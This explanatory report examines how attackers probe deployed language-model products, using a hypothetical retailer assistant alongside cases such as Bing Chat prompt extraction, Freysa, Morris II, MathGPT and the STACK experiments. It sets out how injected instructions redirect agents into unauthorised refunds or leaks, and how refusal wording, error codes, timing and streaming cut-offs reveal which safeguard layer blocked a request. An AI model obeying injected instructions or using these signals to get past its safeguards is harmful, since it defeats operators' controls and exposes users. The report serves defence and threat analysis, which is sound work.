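# Jailbreaking as reconnaissance against deployed language models

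## The parts of a deployed language model and the attacks on it

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far. Companies build these models into search tools, coding assistants and customer-service agents. The developer usually trains the model to decline certain requests (refusal training), and the company that runs the product adds its own restrictions. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do something it was trained or instructed to refuse.

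Jailbreak attempts can produce information even when they fail. A refusal, an odd error message or a partial answer can help an outsider work out which model a product runs on, what instructions it has and what it can access. In security, reconnaissance means gathering information about a target to plan or adapt an attack. A probe is a query that someone sends to learn about the system from its response, whatever the query's subject. What a probe can reveal depends heavily on the software around the model.

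### One request through a retailer's support assistant

A hypothetical retailer has a support assistant on its website. The assistant has three tools, which are functions the model can call. One searches the help documents, one looks up orders and one issues refunds. A customer logs in and writes that her kettle arrived cracked and she wants a refund.

The login system comes first. It identifies the account behind a session and can block unauthorized users, suspend an account or cap the number of messages. It can use the customer's identity but not the meaning of her messages. NIST (2025), the US standards agency's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, lists identity checks and query limits among the measures that can make attacks harder, but adds that such restrictions may also hinder legitimate use.

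The message then reaches an input filter, which is one kind of safety filter. A safety filter is a separate classifier or rule that checks inputs or outputs and can block them. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (Gakh and Bahsi, 2025) compares three open-source packages of such filters and describes several designs. Some use a classifier trained on known attacks, some measure how close a message is in meaning to a database of attacks, some prompt a second language model to act as a security analyst, and some apply fixed text rules. All of these designs examine the wording of the message. In the retailer's system, the input filter has no access to the order history. It also runs before the assistant fetches any documents, so those documents go unchecked unless the developers route them through a filter too.

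Next the application assembles the full prompt. Gakh and Bahsi built a small document assistant as a test target, and it joined the system instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's message, in that order. The system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions and comes before the user's input. The retailer's system prompt might tell the assistant to discuss only the shop and its products, keep its instructions confidential, and refund only goods that arrived damaged or came back within thirty days. A system prompt makes some replies more likely and others less likely, but it can't block any reply by itself.

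To find the returns policy, the assistant searches the help collection and adds the best-matching passages to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Suppose the collection holds both the retailer's own policy pages and product questions and answers that any visitor can post. The prompt may then contain text by people who are neither the operator nor the customer. A search component can restrict which documents it returns, for instance to those staff have approved, but it selects passages by relevance and does not check whether they contain commands.

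The model receives all of this at once, so it has more context than any filter. It can refuse to continue, either because of its refusal training or because of an instruction in the system prompt. However, it cannot inspect the kettle, and if the customer claims to be a store manager, the only evidence available to it is her words and the rest of the prompt.

The model's output is either a final answer or a structured request that names a tool and its parameters. The application executes the request, appends the result to the prompt and sends everything back to the model, repeating the cycle until the model gives a final answer. In the kettle example, the first cycle looks up the order and the second issues the refund. Before executing a request, ordinary program code can check that the order belongs to the logged-in account, that the refund does not exceed the price paid and that nobody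 has refunded the order already. If developers have programmed these checks, they apply regardless of what the model has read or written.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C prioritizes such deterministic safeguards over attempts to keep malicious content away from the model. He says developers who omit these safeguards should assume that an attacker can do anything that direct access to the tools would allow.

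An output filter examines the reply before the customer receives it, and can withhold it. One technique is to put a distinctive string, called a "canary", in the system prompt and raise an alarm if it appears in a reply. Gakh and Bahsi found that two of their three packages implemented this check so poorly that it failed to detect leaks of the system prompt, and they proposed repairs. An output filter that examines only the final reply runs after the tools, so it can withhold the message confirming a refund but can't undo the refund.

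Logging is the only part of the system that covers many requests and sessions. It doesn't block a request as it arrives, but the operator can use the logs later to ban an account or fix a fault. David C recommends recording the model's full input and output, along with its tool calls. He reasons that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so a run of failed tool calls may reveal one early.

### Attacks on refusals and attacks on instructions

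The model processes the operator's rules, the customer's complaint and a stranger's posted answer as a single stream of tokens. Developers tag each part with its role, and *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the intended ranking of these roles. System prompts should outrank user messages, and the model should treat tool output, which includes retrieved documents, as information and never as instructions. The model learns to follow this ranking in training, but the software does not guarantee that it will.

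David C contrasts the weakness with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a field on a web page. Programmers can prevent this attack with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database engine never treats the field's contents as a command. A language model has no equivalent protection, because it does not inherently distinguish data from instructions and only predicts the next token. He therefore suspects that nobody may ever fully mitigate the problem, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after a known class of flaw in which a privileged program misuses its privileges on behalf of someone who has none.

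Prompt injection exploits this by placing an attacker's instructions in a model's input, either directly as the user or indirectly through content the model reads. In a direct injection, the retailer's customer might write a fake notice from head office announcing a more generous refund policy. In an indirect injection, someone might post the same notice as an answer to a product question, and the assistant might retrieve it weeks later for an innocent customer. The two attacks require different access. NIST links direct injection to query access, which is the ability to send the model queries and receive its output, and indirect injection to control over a resource the model will read. The victims also differ, since an indirect injection often harms the user.

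An injection does not require an attacker. *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025), a series of posts by the developer who coined the term, describes how somebody demonstrated a retrieval system using the manual for his software. Asked about the meaning of life, the chatbot answered as a witty gerbil. This type of search always returns the passages most similar to the question, even if none is relevant, and the closest match in the manual was a release note with a sample prompt that told a model to play a gerbil.

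A jailbreak instead targets the model's refusals. Someone who sends the retailer's assistant a request for dangerous instructions disguised as a scene in a novel is trying to get past the refusal training that the model's developer supplied. The same message might succeed on the bare model with no retailer involved. Willison calls an attack prompt injection only if it depends on trusted and untrusted text being joined.

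Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, treat injection and jailbreaking as separate steps that often occur together. An injection gets the attacker's instructions into the model's input, and a jailbreak gets the model past a limit that would otherwise stop it from acting on them. They add that injection alone can be enough if the instructions ask for something the model would do anyway. The retailer's refund tool exists to pay out money, and refusal training gives a model little reason to regard a refund as harmful, so a planted instruction to refund an order may need no jailbreak.

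It also affects what the retailer should buy. Willison warns that a detection product trained on jailbreak examples may block a plea for a napalm recipe but let through an instruction to search someone's email and forward the sales figures. That instruction isn't offensive or dangerous outside the application that receives it, and neither is a false refund notice.

Prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap, mainly because operators write many of their restrictions into the system prompt. A customer who gets round the thirty-day rule with a forged notice has injected instructions, and has also jailbroken the model by making it do what its instructions tell it to refuse. Willison notes that jailbreaking techniques can also defeat defences against injection that themselves rely on a model. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as prompt injection only if it impersonates a more privileged role,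 and regard jailbreaking as the broader term within chat.

The classification of jailbreaking is still disputed. An earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy put it under direct prompt injection, which Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, called a mistake. The 2025 edition defines a jailbreak as a kind of direct prompting attack, a class that also includes direct prompt injection. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in the US research organisation's catalogue of attack techniques, extends the word to changes in a model's weights, the numbers set during training. An outsider using the retailer's chat window cannot change the weights, so the narrower sense of a jailbreak, as an input, is the relevant one for deployed products.

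System prompt extraction means getting the model to output the operator's instructions. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* describes an early case in which the Stanford student Kevin Liu told Microsoft's Bing Chat to disregard its instructions and then asked what was written at the start of its input. The chatbot disclosed the instructions. Extraction is a goal that attackers can pursue by several methods. It is also a jailbreak if the retailer's prompt tells the model to keep the instructions confidential. Without that rule, simply asking for them may be enough. Extraction can also reveal the tool descriptions, which sit beside the instructions in the prompt, and Gakh and Bahsi observe that some attacks leak both.

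### Why an attacker with only query access needs reconnaissance

Before breaking into an ordinary computer system, an intruder finds out which machines can be reached from outside, what software and versions they run, and who has access to them. Exploits tend to be specific, so one that works against a certain version of a mail server is useless against another product, and trying everything at random is slow and conspicuous. Brodt and colleagues note that this reconnaissance comes before the break-in in the classic kill chain, which describes an attack as a sequence of stages. An attacker who can only query the retailer's assistant starts with less information than most intruders. They cannot see the source code, the system prompt or the list of tools, and they don't know which model it uses unless the retailer advertises it. After a refusal, they cannot tell immediately whether it came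 from the model or a filter, although the two call for different next moves. Their main evidence is the assistant's replies. Some programming interfaces also return data such as the probabilities of individual tokens, but a support chat normally returns only plain text.

An attacker who knows the target needs fewer attempts. MITRE reports that jailbreak prompts may be specific to one model or family of models and that attackers revise them until they succeed. Reconnaissance is important when the attacker wants a particular product to do a particular thing. Someone who sends the same published jailbreak to a hundred chatbots and accepts whatever works, or who only wants a rude sentence to share, has less need for it.

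### Three outcomes of a jailbreak

According to MITRE's entry, attackers jailbreak a model to generate harmful content, reveal information or invoke tools. NIST's taxonomy divides direct prompting attacks in much the same way. For the retailer, the corresponding outcomes are forbidden text, disclosed information about the system and an unauthorised action, which differ in who is harmed and how much.

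Forbidden text might be an insult to a competitor or a set of dangerous instructions. For most operators the likely damage is embarrassment, and Willison calls such jailbreaks "screenshot attacks". He wrote in March 2024 that he had heard of no real case where a jailbroken model enabled a crime that the user could not have committed otherwise. His assessment applied to the models of the time, and it depends on how much a model can add to what a determined person could find elsewhere.

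Information about the system includes the system prompt, the names and parameters of the tools, and the operator's limits. The retailer loses no money when an attacker learns that refunds below some threshold need no human approval, but it may lose money later if the attacker requests a refund just below that threshold. Obtaining information is also easier than achieving the other outcomes, because a refusal may still disclose something.

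An unauthorised action is a tool call that the application executes but the operator did not intend to allow. For example, the refund tool pays for goods that nobody returned, or the order tool fetches a stranger's address. Brodt and colleagues cite Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet. In November 2024, someone obtained $47,000 from it by techniques such as posing as an administrator. They also note that the compromised application's capabilities limit the harm. If the retailer's assistant had no refund tool, the same jailbreak could at most produce a sentence announcing a refund. A model can write that sentence whether or not any money has moved, so the attacker still has to check the bank account to confirm the refund.

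## Where jailbreaking falls in the sequence of an attack

Security writers place jailbreaking at different points in an attack on a product such as the retailer's assistant. In one account, the attacker begins with harmless questions and uses the answers to design a jailbreak. In another, the jailbreak attempt is itself the probe, since even a refusal can be informative. Others put the jailbreak first, and the attacker then explores the system from inside. The order matters to the operator. For example, an alarm that reacts only to jailbreak attempts will miss an attacker who is still asking harmless questions about refunds.

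### Starting with harmless questions

In its guide to reconnaissance, Pillar Security, which sells security testing for AI agents, recommends that testers start by asking the assistant about its role, guidelines, tools and restrictions, and whether it can call on other agents. The answers help the tester choose a way in, a tool to misuse and an outcome to aim for. In the guide's example, OpenAI's GPT-5 Instant declined to reveal its system prompt but answered general questions about itself by describing its role, limits and tools, including the parameters each tool accepts. The guide concludes that a tester with these answers no longer needs the system prompt.

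A customer of the retailer could likewise ask whether the assistant can issue a refund itself or has to pass the request to staff. Honest customers ask the same thing, so the operator has little reason to block the question and can't treat it as a sign of an attack.

However, the answers may be wrong. A model produces a description of itself in the same way as any other text, so it may list a tool it lacks or leave out one it has. Pillar's guide takes GPT-5 Instant's description as accurate. Questions also reveal what the rules are, but an attacker has to test the rules to learn how firmly the model keeps to them. The retailer's assistant might explain that it refunds only damaged or promptly returned goods, then make an exception for a customer who complains for long enough.

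### Learning from failed jailbreaks

An attacker needs feedback to revise a jailbreak prompt until it works, as MITRE describes. Suppose an attacker asks the retailer's assistant for a forbidden refund in two wordings. The assistant flatly refuses the first but responds to the second by asking for the order number. Neither attempt has produced a refund, but the attacker now knows which wording to develop. If the assistant had given the same fixed reply to both, the attacker would have learned little more than that neither worked.

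A large number of attempts is weak evidence of learning. According to a note in the references of Brodt and colleagues, the 482nd attempt obtained the money from Freysa. Persistence or luck could also explain that number, so it doesn't show whether anyone learned from the previous 481 attempts.

Pillar Security warns that refusals can ruin a reconnaissance session, because they stay in the conversation and make the model more likely to refuse again. It advises clearing the chat and starting a new one. This removes the refusals from the model's input, and the attacker keeps what they have learned. The operator's logs still contain the refusals, though, and because the retailer requires a login, the new conversation belongs to the same account.

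An attacker can avoid those logs by practising elsewhere. In Morris II, a research demonstration from March 2024, an email got AI email assistants to copy its instructions into further emails. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the catalogue that contains the LLM Jailbreak entry, includes a case study of it. The researchers first tested prompts on the public interface of the model behind the target system to find injections that worked, then sent the email. This approach requires knowing which model the product uses, and a prompt that works on the bare model may fail once the operator's instructions and filters are added.

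### The techniques in MITRE ATLAS

The catalogue groups attack techniques under sixteen tactics, which are the purposes a technique can serve, and arranges the tactics as the columns of a matrix. These four techniques are the most relevant to the order of jailbreaking and reconnaissance:

| Technique | What the attacker does | Tactic and column | Evidence level |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Prompt Crafting (AML.T0065) | Uses knowledge of the target to write prompts that get past its defences | Resource Development (2) | Realized |
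| LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054) | Gets the model past its safety behaviour or guardrails | Privilege Escalation (7) and Defense Evasion (8) | Realized |
| Discover LLM System Information (AML.T0069) | Finds the system prompt, special characters or the keywords for available functions | Discovery (10) | Demonstrated |
| Extract LLM System Prompt (AML.T0056) | Obtains the operator's instructions | Exfiltration (15) | Feasible |

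MITRE lists jailbreaking under two tactics, depending on the attacker's purpose. It falls under Defense Evasion when the attacker wants the model to reveal information or write harmful content, and under Privilege Escalation when the attacker wants the model to invoke tools. MITRE names discovering system information as one use of a jailbreak. The matrix, read from left to right, therefore seems to support the view that jailbreaking comes before exploration, which appears in a later column.

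The descriptions of the techniques suggest that an attack need not follow the columns in order. Prompt Crafting is in the second column, yet it relies on knowledge that the attacker has already acquired. According to MITRE D3FEND's *Discover LLM System Information*, the same entry in a companion catalogue, attackers can use what they find to write malicious prompts. An attacker can therefore take a discovery from the tenth column, return to the second, and repeat the process.

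One case study departs even further from the order of the columns. The MathGPT application used GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to turn maths problems into Python code. An outsider read about typical prompt injections, then tried the application's sample problems and some of their own until they suspected that it ran the generated code directly. They tested this with an injection that only made the program print a greeting. When this worked, they got the model to write code that displayed the server's settings, including the application's secret key for GPT-3. MITRE places the greeting test in the thirteenth column, although it preceded the step labelled Initial Access, which is in the third.

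MITRE records these prompts as injections, not jailbreaks. Even so, in one attack the outsider learned from ordinary use, a test and a search inside the system.

MITRE's catalogue also uses "reconnaissance" more narrowly than this report does. Its Reconnaissance tactic covers gathering information to plan future operations, for example by reading a company's research papers. The technique Discover AI Agent Configuration includes asking an agent which tools it has. MITRE lists it under a different tactic, Discovery, even if the attacker asks before attempting any jailbreak.

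MITRE lists the system prompt in two places for a similar reason. Under Discovery, the attacker wants the prompt in order to understand the system and get round its guardrails. Under Exfiltration, MITRE treats it as valuable intellectual property that someone may want to steal. The same leaked text could serve both purposes, and the attacker might find it in a configuration file without jailbreaking anything.

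MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) introduced the evidence levels in September 2025 and defined the lowest, Feasible, as shown to work in a research or academic setting. MITRE gives extracting a system prompt this rating, which is surprisingly cautious given that a student had already done it to Bing Chat, a public product. MITRE also rates discovering a system prompt one level higher than extracting it, although the two can be the same act. The levels are therefore a rough guide to how often attackers use a technique.

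The table reflects the July 2026 release. MITRE's *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026) announced a move to monthly releases, so details may change quickly. MITRE added the entries for jailbreaking and prompt extraction in October 2023, and those for Prompt Crafting and Discover LLM System Information in March 2025. It last modified all four on 27 May 2026. Most of the catalogue has the same date, so the date alone doesn't show that their meaning changed.

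### The promptware kill chain

Brodt and colleagues argue that prompt injections have developed into a kind of malware, which they call promptware. Promptware is text, images or audio that explothe model inside an application to misuse the application's data and permissions. Their kill chain has seven stages, with jailbreaking second and reconnaissance third. The last column below shows how many of the 36 incidents and studies in their table include each stage.

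| Stage | What happens | Cases, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial access | The attacker's instructions enter the model's input (prompt injection) | 36 |
| 2. Privilege escalation | The model gets past a limit that would block the instructions (jailbreaking) | 33 |
| 3. Reconnaissance | The instructions direct the model to examine the application around it | 1 |
| 4. Persistence | The instructions survive beyond a single response | 17 |
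| 5. Command and control | The model fetches new instructions from the attacker | 2 |
| 6. Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, users, applications or devices | 11 |
| 7. Actions on objective | The attacker achieves the goal, such as stealing data or money | 36 |

In the retailer's case, initial access occurs when the assistant retrieves a stranger's malicious answer to a product question. If the answer asks for something the model would refuse, it must also contain a jailbreak. The answer might then direct the model to list its tools and the customer data in its prompt, and to choose the next step from that list. The attack persists as long as the answer stays in the help collection, because any question that retrieves it starts the attack again. Persistence is more reliable if the instructions enter an assistant's long-term memory, because the application then adds them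 to every later conversation.

Command and control has stricter requirements, because the attacker needs both a persistent foothold and an application that fetches text from the internet. None of the retailer's three tools does this. Brodt and colleagues found only two cases that met their definition of command and control. In some other cases, the attacker used an injection to run code on the victim's machine and then controlled the machine with conventional malware. Lateral movement might occur if the retailer's assistant copied the malicious instructions into a message that a courier company's assistant later read.

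An intruder in an ordinary computer system escalates privileges by, for example, gaining an administrator's permissions. A model has no administrator account, so Brodt and colleagues define privilege as the model's willingness to use abilities it was trained, or instructed by the system prompt, to withhold. The analogy is useful but limited. A jailbroken assistant may request a refund it would otherwise have refused to request, but code that compares the refund with the price paid can still reject the request.

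Reconnaissance comes third because the sequence describes attacks such as planting instructions on a website. The attacker may not know which application will read the instructions and is not present when it does, so the instructions have to get the model to find out which files, agents, databases and actions are available. Unlike reconnaissance in the classic kill chain, this happens after the break-in, and the model itself gathers the information and uses it to select the next step.

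Brodt and colleagues call the stage optional because, in many attacks, the prompt's author has already fixed all the later steps for a particular application. They also say that attackers may skip stages, merge them or carry out several at once, and they offer the chain as an aid to thinking rather than a rigid classification.

### What the 36 cases show

The cases run from February 2023 to January 2026 and include both researchers' demonstrations and real incidents such as the Freysa theft. Only one is marked as including reconnaissance, an August 2024 demonstration by Cohen, Bitton and Nassi that Brodt and colleagues call the first with explicit reconnaissance. After a role-play jailbreak, the prompt got the model to identify the application's assets and choose what to do next. The attack could make the application unavailable or alter a database table.

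The only example is weak support for a whole stage, and it comes from the same research group, since Nassi is also one of the kill chain's four authors. The table describes the target as an application powered by generative AI and names no commercial product. It lists the means of entry as a direct prompt, so the attacker was the application's user. The example shows that a prompt can direct a model to explore its surroundings, but it doesn't show this where it would be most useful, when planted text reaches an unknown application.

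The published totals for longer attacks are inconsistent. The abstract reports at least 21 attacks with four or more stages, and the introduction at least fifteen. The summary table gives 22, and a count of the individual rows agrees:

| Period | Cases | Four stages | Five stages | Four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 9 | 6 | 15 |
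| Total | 36 | 13 | 9 | 22 |

The introduction's figure of fifteen matches the count for the most recent period alone. The figure of 21 may come from the text, which counts only two five-stage attacks in 2024, while the table lists three. Fifteen and 21 are both true as minimums, but 22 is the better figure. No attack in the set reached more than five stages.

Brodt and colleagues interpret the rise from 2023 as an evolution towards multistep attacks. The increase is clear within their sample, though the first period contains only three cases. They selected prominent incidents, so the figures don't measure how common such attacks are. The targets also changed, with seven of the 21 latest cases involving coding assistants, which can often run code and read credentials. An attack on a product with memory and many tools can include stages that are impossible against a plain chatbot.

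The privilege escalation labels, which apply to 33 cases, cover much more than overcoming a refusal, so that count is not evidence that nearly every attack requires a jailbreak. Two cases involve a role-play jailbreak and ten an instruction override. Others have labels such as "approval bypass" and "auto tool invocation", which seem to describe weaknesses in the application's own controls as much as anything the model refused to do. The remaining three cases have no escalation. In two of them, hidden text in an image or on a web page was enough to manipulate the model's answer.

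The table can't show that attackers rarely do reconnaissance. Its reconnaissance column records whether the injected prompt directed the model to explore the application, and no column records what the attacker learned beforehand. Morris II has a blank in the reconnaissance column, although its creators had tested prompts on the target's underlying model. A blank may even indicate thorough preparation, because an attacker who fixed every step in advance for a specific application must have learned about it somehow, perhaps from its documentation or from using it.

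The same distinction affects the paper's review of defences, which found no mitigation for the reconnaissance stage. That finding concerns exploration by an injected prompt, and it partly reflects how the paper classifies defences. For instance, the paper lists least-privilege tool access under lateral movement, but limiting a model to the tools for its current task may also leave less for an injected prompt to discover.

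### Which order fits which attack

The attackers in the three accounts differ mainly in whether they can read the replies and how much they already know about the application.

An attacker using the retailer's chat sees every reply and has good reason to begin with questions, which take little effort and look like ordinary customer enquiries. If the assistant explains its refund rules and those rules contain a gap, the attacker may never need a jailbreak. Attempted jailbreaks become useful as probes when the attacker knows the rules but not whether the model will follow them. They work best when the replies vary enough to compare and the attacker can easily try again. They are a poor strategy if the operator suspends accounts after a few blocked messages.

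In a direct chat, jailbreaking before exploring makes sense only if a refusal protects something the attacker needs and can't get by asking differently. A rule that keeps the tool list confidential might do this, but one that protects only the text of the system prompt may not, judging by how readily GPT-5 Instant describes its tools.

An attacker who uses an indirect injection usually can't read the model's replies. If they also don't know which application will process the planted text, reconnaissance has to happen after the injection, and after a jailbreak if the model would otherwise refuse to cooperate. The promptware kill chain's order fits best in this situation.

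An attacker with one target in mind can explore beforehand instead. They could open an ordinary account with the retailer, ask what the assistant can do, test wordings in their own chat and then post a finished instruction as a product answer. When the assistant retrieves it in response to another customer's question, that customer's log will contain the injected instruction and any resulting tool call, but no sign of reconnaissance. The questions and failed attempts will be in the attacker's log, possibly from weeks earlier.

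## What refusals and error messages reveal

A failed attempt is more useful to an attacker if the reply shows which part of the retailer's system stopped it: the input filter, the model, the code that checks refunds or the output filter. New wording may get a request past a filter or the model, but not past the refund code.

### Reading a single response

A refusal that addresses the details of the request probably comes from the model, which composes a new reply each time, while a filter more often triggers a fixed message. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks on layered defences, gives this difference as one way to tell which layer blocked the request.

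An example that OpenAI published for GPT-5.5 shows both kinds of refusal. When a user asks for a program that exploits a known software flaw, they get either a fixed notice that the chat raised a possible cybersecurity risk or a reply in which the model declines to write the exploit and offers a tool for finding vulnerable versions instead. The notice reveals only the topic that caused the block. The reply also shows roughly where the limit lies, since the model will help detect the flaw but not exploit it.

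The wording of a refusal can mislead, though. If the retailer's refund code rejects a request, the application passes the result to the model, which explains it to the customer in its own words. The reply looks like the model's decision, but the code made the decision, so rephrasing the request won't change the outcome.

An error code comes from the software around the model. It may identify a safety filter, or it may only mean that the server is overloaded or the message is malformed.

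Timing can distinguish layers that produce identical text. An input filter can block a message before the model generates anything, so a very fast refusal points to that filter. An output filter that reads complete answers can act only after the model has finished one. According to OpenAI's guide for developers, the company may also delay a response while it runs additional checks, and no text appears if they fail. However, an OpenAI help page said in June 2026 that a high volume of risky requests could lead to checks on every request from the account, whatever its subject, so a slow answer might reflect the account's earlier requests rather than the current one.

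Many products stream their answers, displaying the text as the model generates it. If an answer stops halfway, an output filter may have cut it off, and the last words show approximately where. McKenzie and colleagues warn that an attacker could collect the beginnings of several blocked answers and piece much of the content together. But an answer can also stop for ordinary reasons listed in Anthropic's guide *Stop reasons and fallback*, such as reaching a length limit.

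A single response is weak evidence because models choose each token partly at random. Suppose the retailer's assistant refuses wording A nine times in ten and wording B seven times in ten. An attacker who tries each once will see both refused 63% of the time and learn nothing about which is better. There is a 27% chance that only B works, and a 7% chance that only A works, in which case the attacker would wrongly conclude that A is better. Trying each wording twenty times would produce, on average, two successes for A and six for B, but would leave forty messages in the operator's logs.

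Filters also block harmless requests by mistake, and an attacker can't learn from those blocks where the real limit lies. In *Azure OpenAI API*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, a developer describes a user who had switched off a bot's daily report and then asked for it on the tenth of each month. Microsoft's filter blocked the request as a jailbreak, and the developer found the filter's behaviour inconsistent.

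### The value of knowing which layer blocked

Suppose an attempt must pass an input filter, the model's refusal training and an output filter. A fresh attempt passes them independently, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.1. The chance of passing all three is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0005. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attempt worked therefore needs 1/0.0005, or 2,000, attempts on average.

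If the attacker can tell which layer blocked each attempt, and can keep whatever got past one layer while working on the next, the input filter takes 1/0.05 = 20 attempts on average and the other two layers take 10 each, for a total of about 40. (The total is exactly 38 if the attempt that passes one layer also counts as the first try at the next.) The average number of attempts for each layer is added to the total, rather than multiplied as in the first case.

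The figure of 40 depends on two assumptions. The first is that the attacker can identify which layer blocked an attempt. If they can't identify it at all, the expected number of attempts returns to 2,000. If they can recognise only the input filter, they need on average 20 attempts to pass it and then 100 to pass the other two layers together (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). The total is 120, so even partial knowledge removes most of the protection.

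The second assumption is that an attacker who gets past one layer can still get past it after revising the message. In practice, a change that helps with the model may cause the input filter to block the message again. If each layer already beaten lets a revised attempt through only half the time, the three stages take 20, 20 and 40 attempts. If every revision loses all earlier progress, the attacker again needs 2,000 attempts.

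The starting figure of 2,000 is also correct only if the layers are independent. Layers built from similar models may miss the same things. In the extreme case, everything that passes the input filter also passes the other two, so the attacker needs only 20 attempts and gains nothing by identifying layers. The figure can also be too low, because a disguise that hides a request from a filter may confuse the model so badly that its answer is useless.

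| Situation | Expected attempts |
|---|---|
| The attacker can't identify the blocking layer | 2,000 |
| The attacker can recognise only the input filter | 120 |
| The attacker can identify every layer, but beaten layers pass revisions half the time | 80 |
| The attacker can identify every layer and keeps every gain | 40 |
| Anything that passes the input filter passes the rest | 20 |

These probabilities are invented, and account suspensions may stop even the attacker who needs 20.

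### The STACK experiments

McKenzie and colleagues, mainly at the research organisation FAR.AI and the UK's AI Security Institute, tested the same idea on working models. They put an input filter and an output filter around Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model. Each filter was Gemma 2, another public model, given instructions and examples for recognising harmful text. The test requests came from ClearHarm, a collection of unambiguously harmful questions, many about weapons. An existing attack that rephrases requests persuasively never succeeded against this combination.

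The researchers then attacked the components one at a time. In the main experiment, the attacker could send messages only to the complete system but could see which component had blocked each one. The best of four final versions of this attack succeeded on 71% of the harmful requests. An attack succeeded if at least one of 40 rephrasings of the request got an answer that a judging model gave its highest harmfulness rating.

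In a second experiment, the attacker was not supposed to know which component had blocked a message. The researchers developed the attack against a substitute system that they controlled, with filters based on a different model, and then used it on the target, where it succeeded on 33% of the requests. To save time, however, they chose the most promising candidate attacks by testing them on the target's individual components. They argue that an attacker could make the same choice by testing against the complete system, but they didn't show this, so 33% may be somewhat high for someone without access to the individual components.

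The gap between 71% and 33% also does not isolate the value of identifying the blocking component, because the researchers developed the two attacks differently. The first used 507 hours of computing on a high-end processor and cost about $1,000, while the second used 15 hours and cost about $30. Neither figure includes the experiments needed to find good settings. The second attack also requires only 40 messages to the target for each harmful request, so it is harder to notice in the logs. An operator who hides the blocking component may therefore stop the more successful attack but still face the cheaper, less noticeable one.

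The test favoured the defence in one respect, because the researchers set the filters so strictly that the system rejected 15% of harmless requests, a rate they consider impractical for most products. But they did not test filters that read an answer as the model streams it, and they expected the second attack to fail against those.

The paper also reports weaknesses in two commercial systems, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, found by attacking their components separately. The success rates of 71% and 33% do not apply to these systems. At the time, Claude Opus 4's responses disclosed which component had blocked a request, while an attacker on GPT-5 had to infer this from indirect signs across several queries. Both companies have since released newer models and changed what they disclose.

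### What developers receive and what they can withhold

Developers send requests to a hosted model through an application programming interface (API), and the API's response usually contains more than a customer needs to see. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, Google's *Safety and content filters* and Microsoft's guide to its content filters describe the signals a developer can get:

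| Provider | What the developer receives after a block | What an attacker could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A stop reason of "refusal", usually with a policy category and a short explanation | That a filter acted, on which subject, and whether the answer had begun |
| OpenAI | An error code for suspected cybersecurity misuse, sometimes partway through an answer | The subject, but not always whether the cause was this request or earlier ones |
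| Google | A reason for blocking the prompt, such as "prohibited content" or "other" | That the block concerned the input, and sometimes why |
| Microsoft | Results for several kinds of content with a severity level, and an optional yes-or-no result for jailbreaks | Which filter acted and how serious it rated the content |

Anthropic has disclosed more about refusals since Claude Opus 4. An earlier Chinese edition of its streaming guide, *流式拒绝* ("Streaming refusals"), shows a response with only a stop reason and warns developers not to expect a message with it. The current English version, *Handle streaming refusals*, adds the category and explanation. It also lists three formats: a block by a filter has the special stop reason, invalid input produces an error, and the model's own refusals arrive as ordinary text. Developers can therefore still tell whether a filter or the model refused,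 which McKenzie and colleagues advised companies to hide.

Anthropic has made some of this probing more expensive. It now charges for certain requests that its filters block before the model produces any output, including those about biology. The charges are meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, according to the company. It chose categories in which its filters rarely block harmless requests. Cybersecurity requests blocked before any output are still free.

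Developers who use OpenAI's models also get more detail than they once did. In August 2025, one posted a GPT-5 error on the company's forum, under the title *Why are simple prompts flagged as violating policy?*, and the message said only that the prompt might violate the usage policy. The newer cybersecurity error code identifies the subject that triggered it. The code can mean that OpenAI has suspended access because of earlier activity or, for customers whose data OpenAI doesn't retain, that a filter blocked a single request.

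For end users, however, OpenAI has moved toward disclosing less. Its June 2026 help page listed a new general notice, "This content can't be shown", beside older notices that mentioned cybersecurity or biological risk. A later version of the page, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, no longer lists what triggers the checks.

The retailer can hide much of this from its customers. The API's response goes to the retailer's own server, which can replace every code and category with a single sentence before anything appears in the chat window. Anthropic recommends that developers write their own messages for these cases. Google's API returns feedback on the prompt and on the answer in separate fields, so an application that displayed the raw response would show an attacker whether the prompt or the answer had caused the block.

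The model's own refusals are harder to hide, because they look like any other answer and the retailer's software has to recognise them before it can replace them. McKenzie and colleagues suggest instead having the model write the refusal whenever a filter blocks a request. They also suggest sending every request through all the stages, even after an early block, so that the response time reveals less, though the retailer would then pay for answers that nobody reads. They doubt that even these measures can hide everything, since attackers have often found similar indirect signals in other computer systems.

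The retailer can't hide the provider's block reasons from an attacker who practises on the underlying model, as the Morris II researchers did, because the provider gives developer accounts the full reasons.

### The case for explaining refusals

The developer whose bot could not reschedule a report at least had something to investigate, because Microsoft's error listed the result of each filter and only the jailbreak detector had fired. If Microsoft had returned the same refusal for every cause, the developer might have spent days rewriting the bot's instructions.

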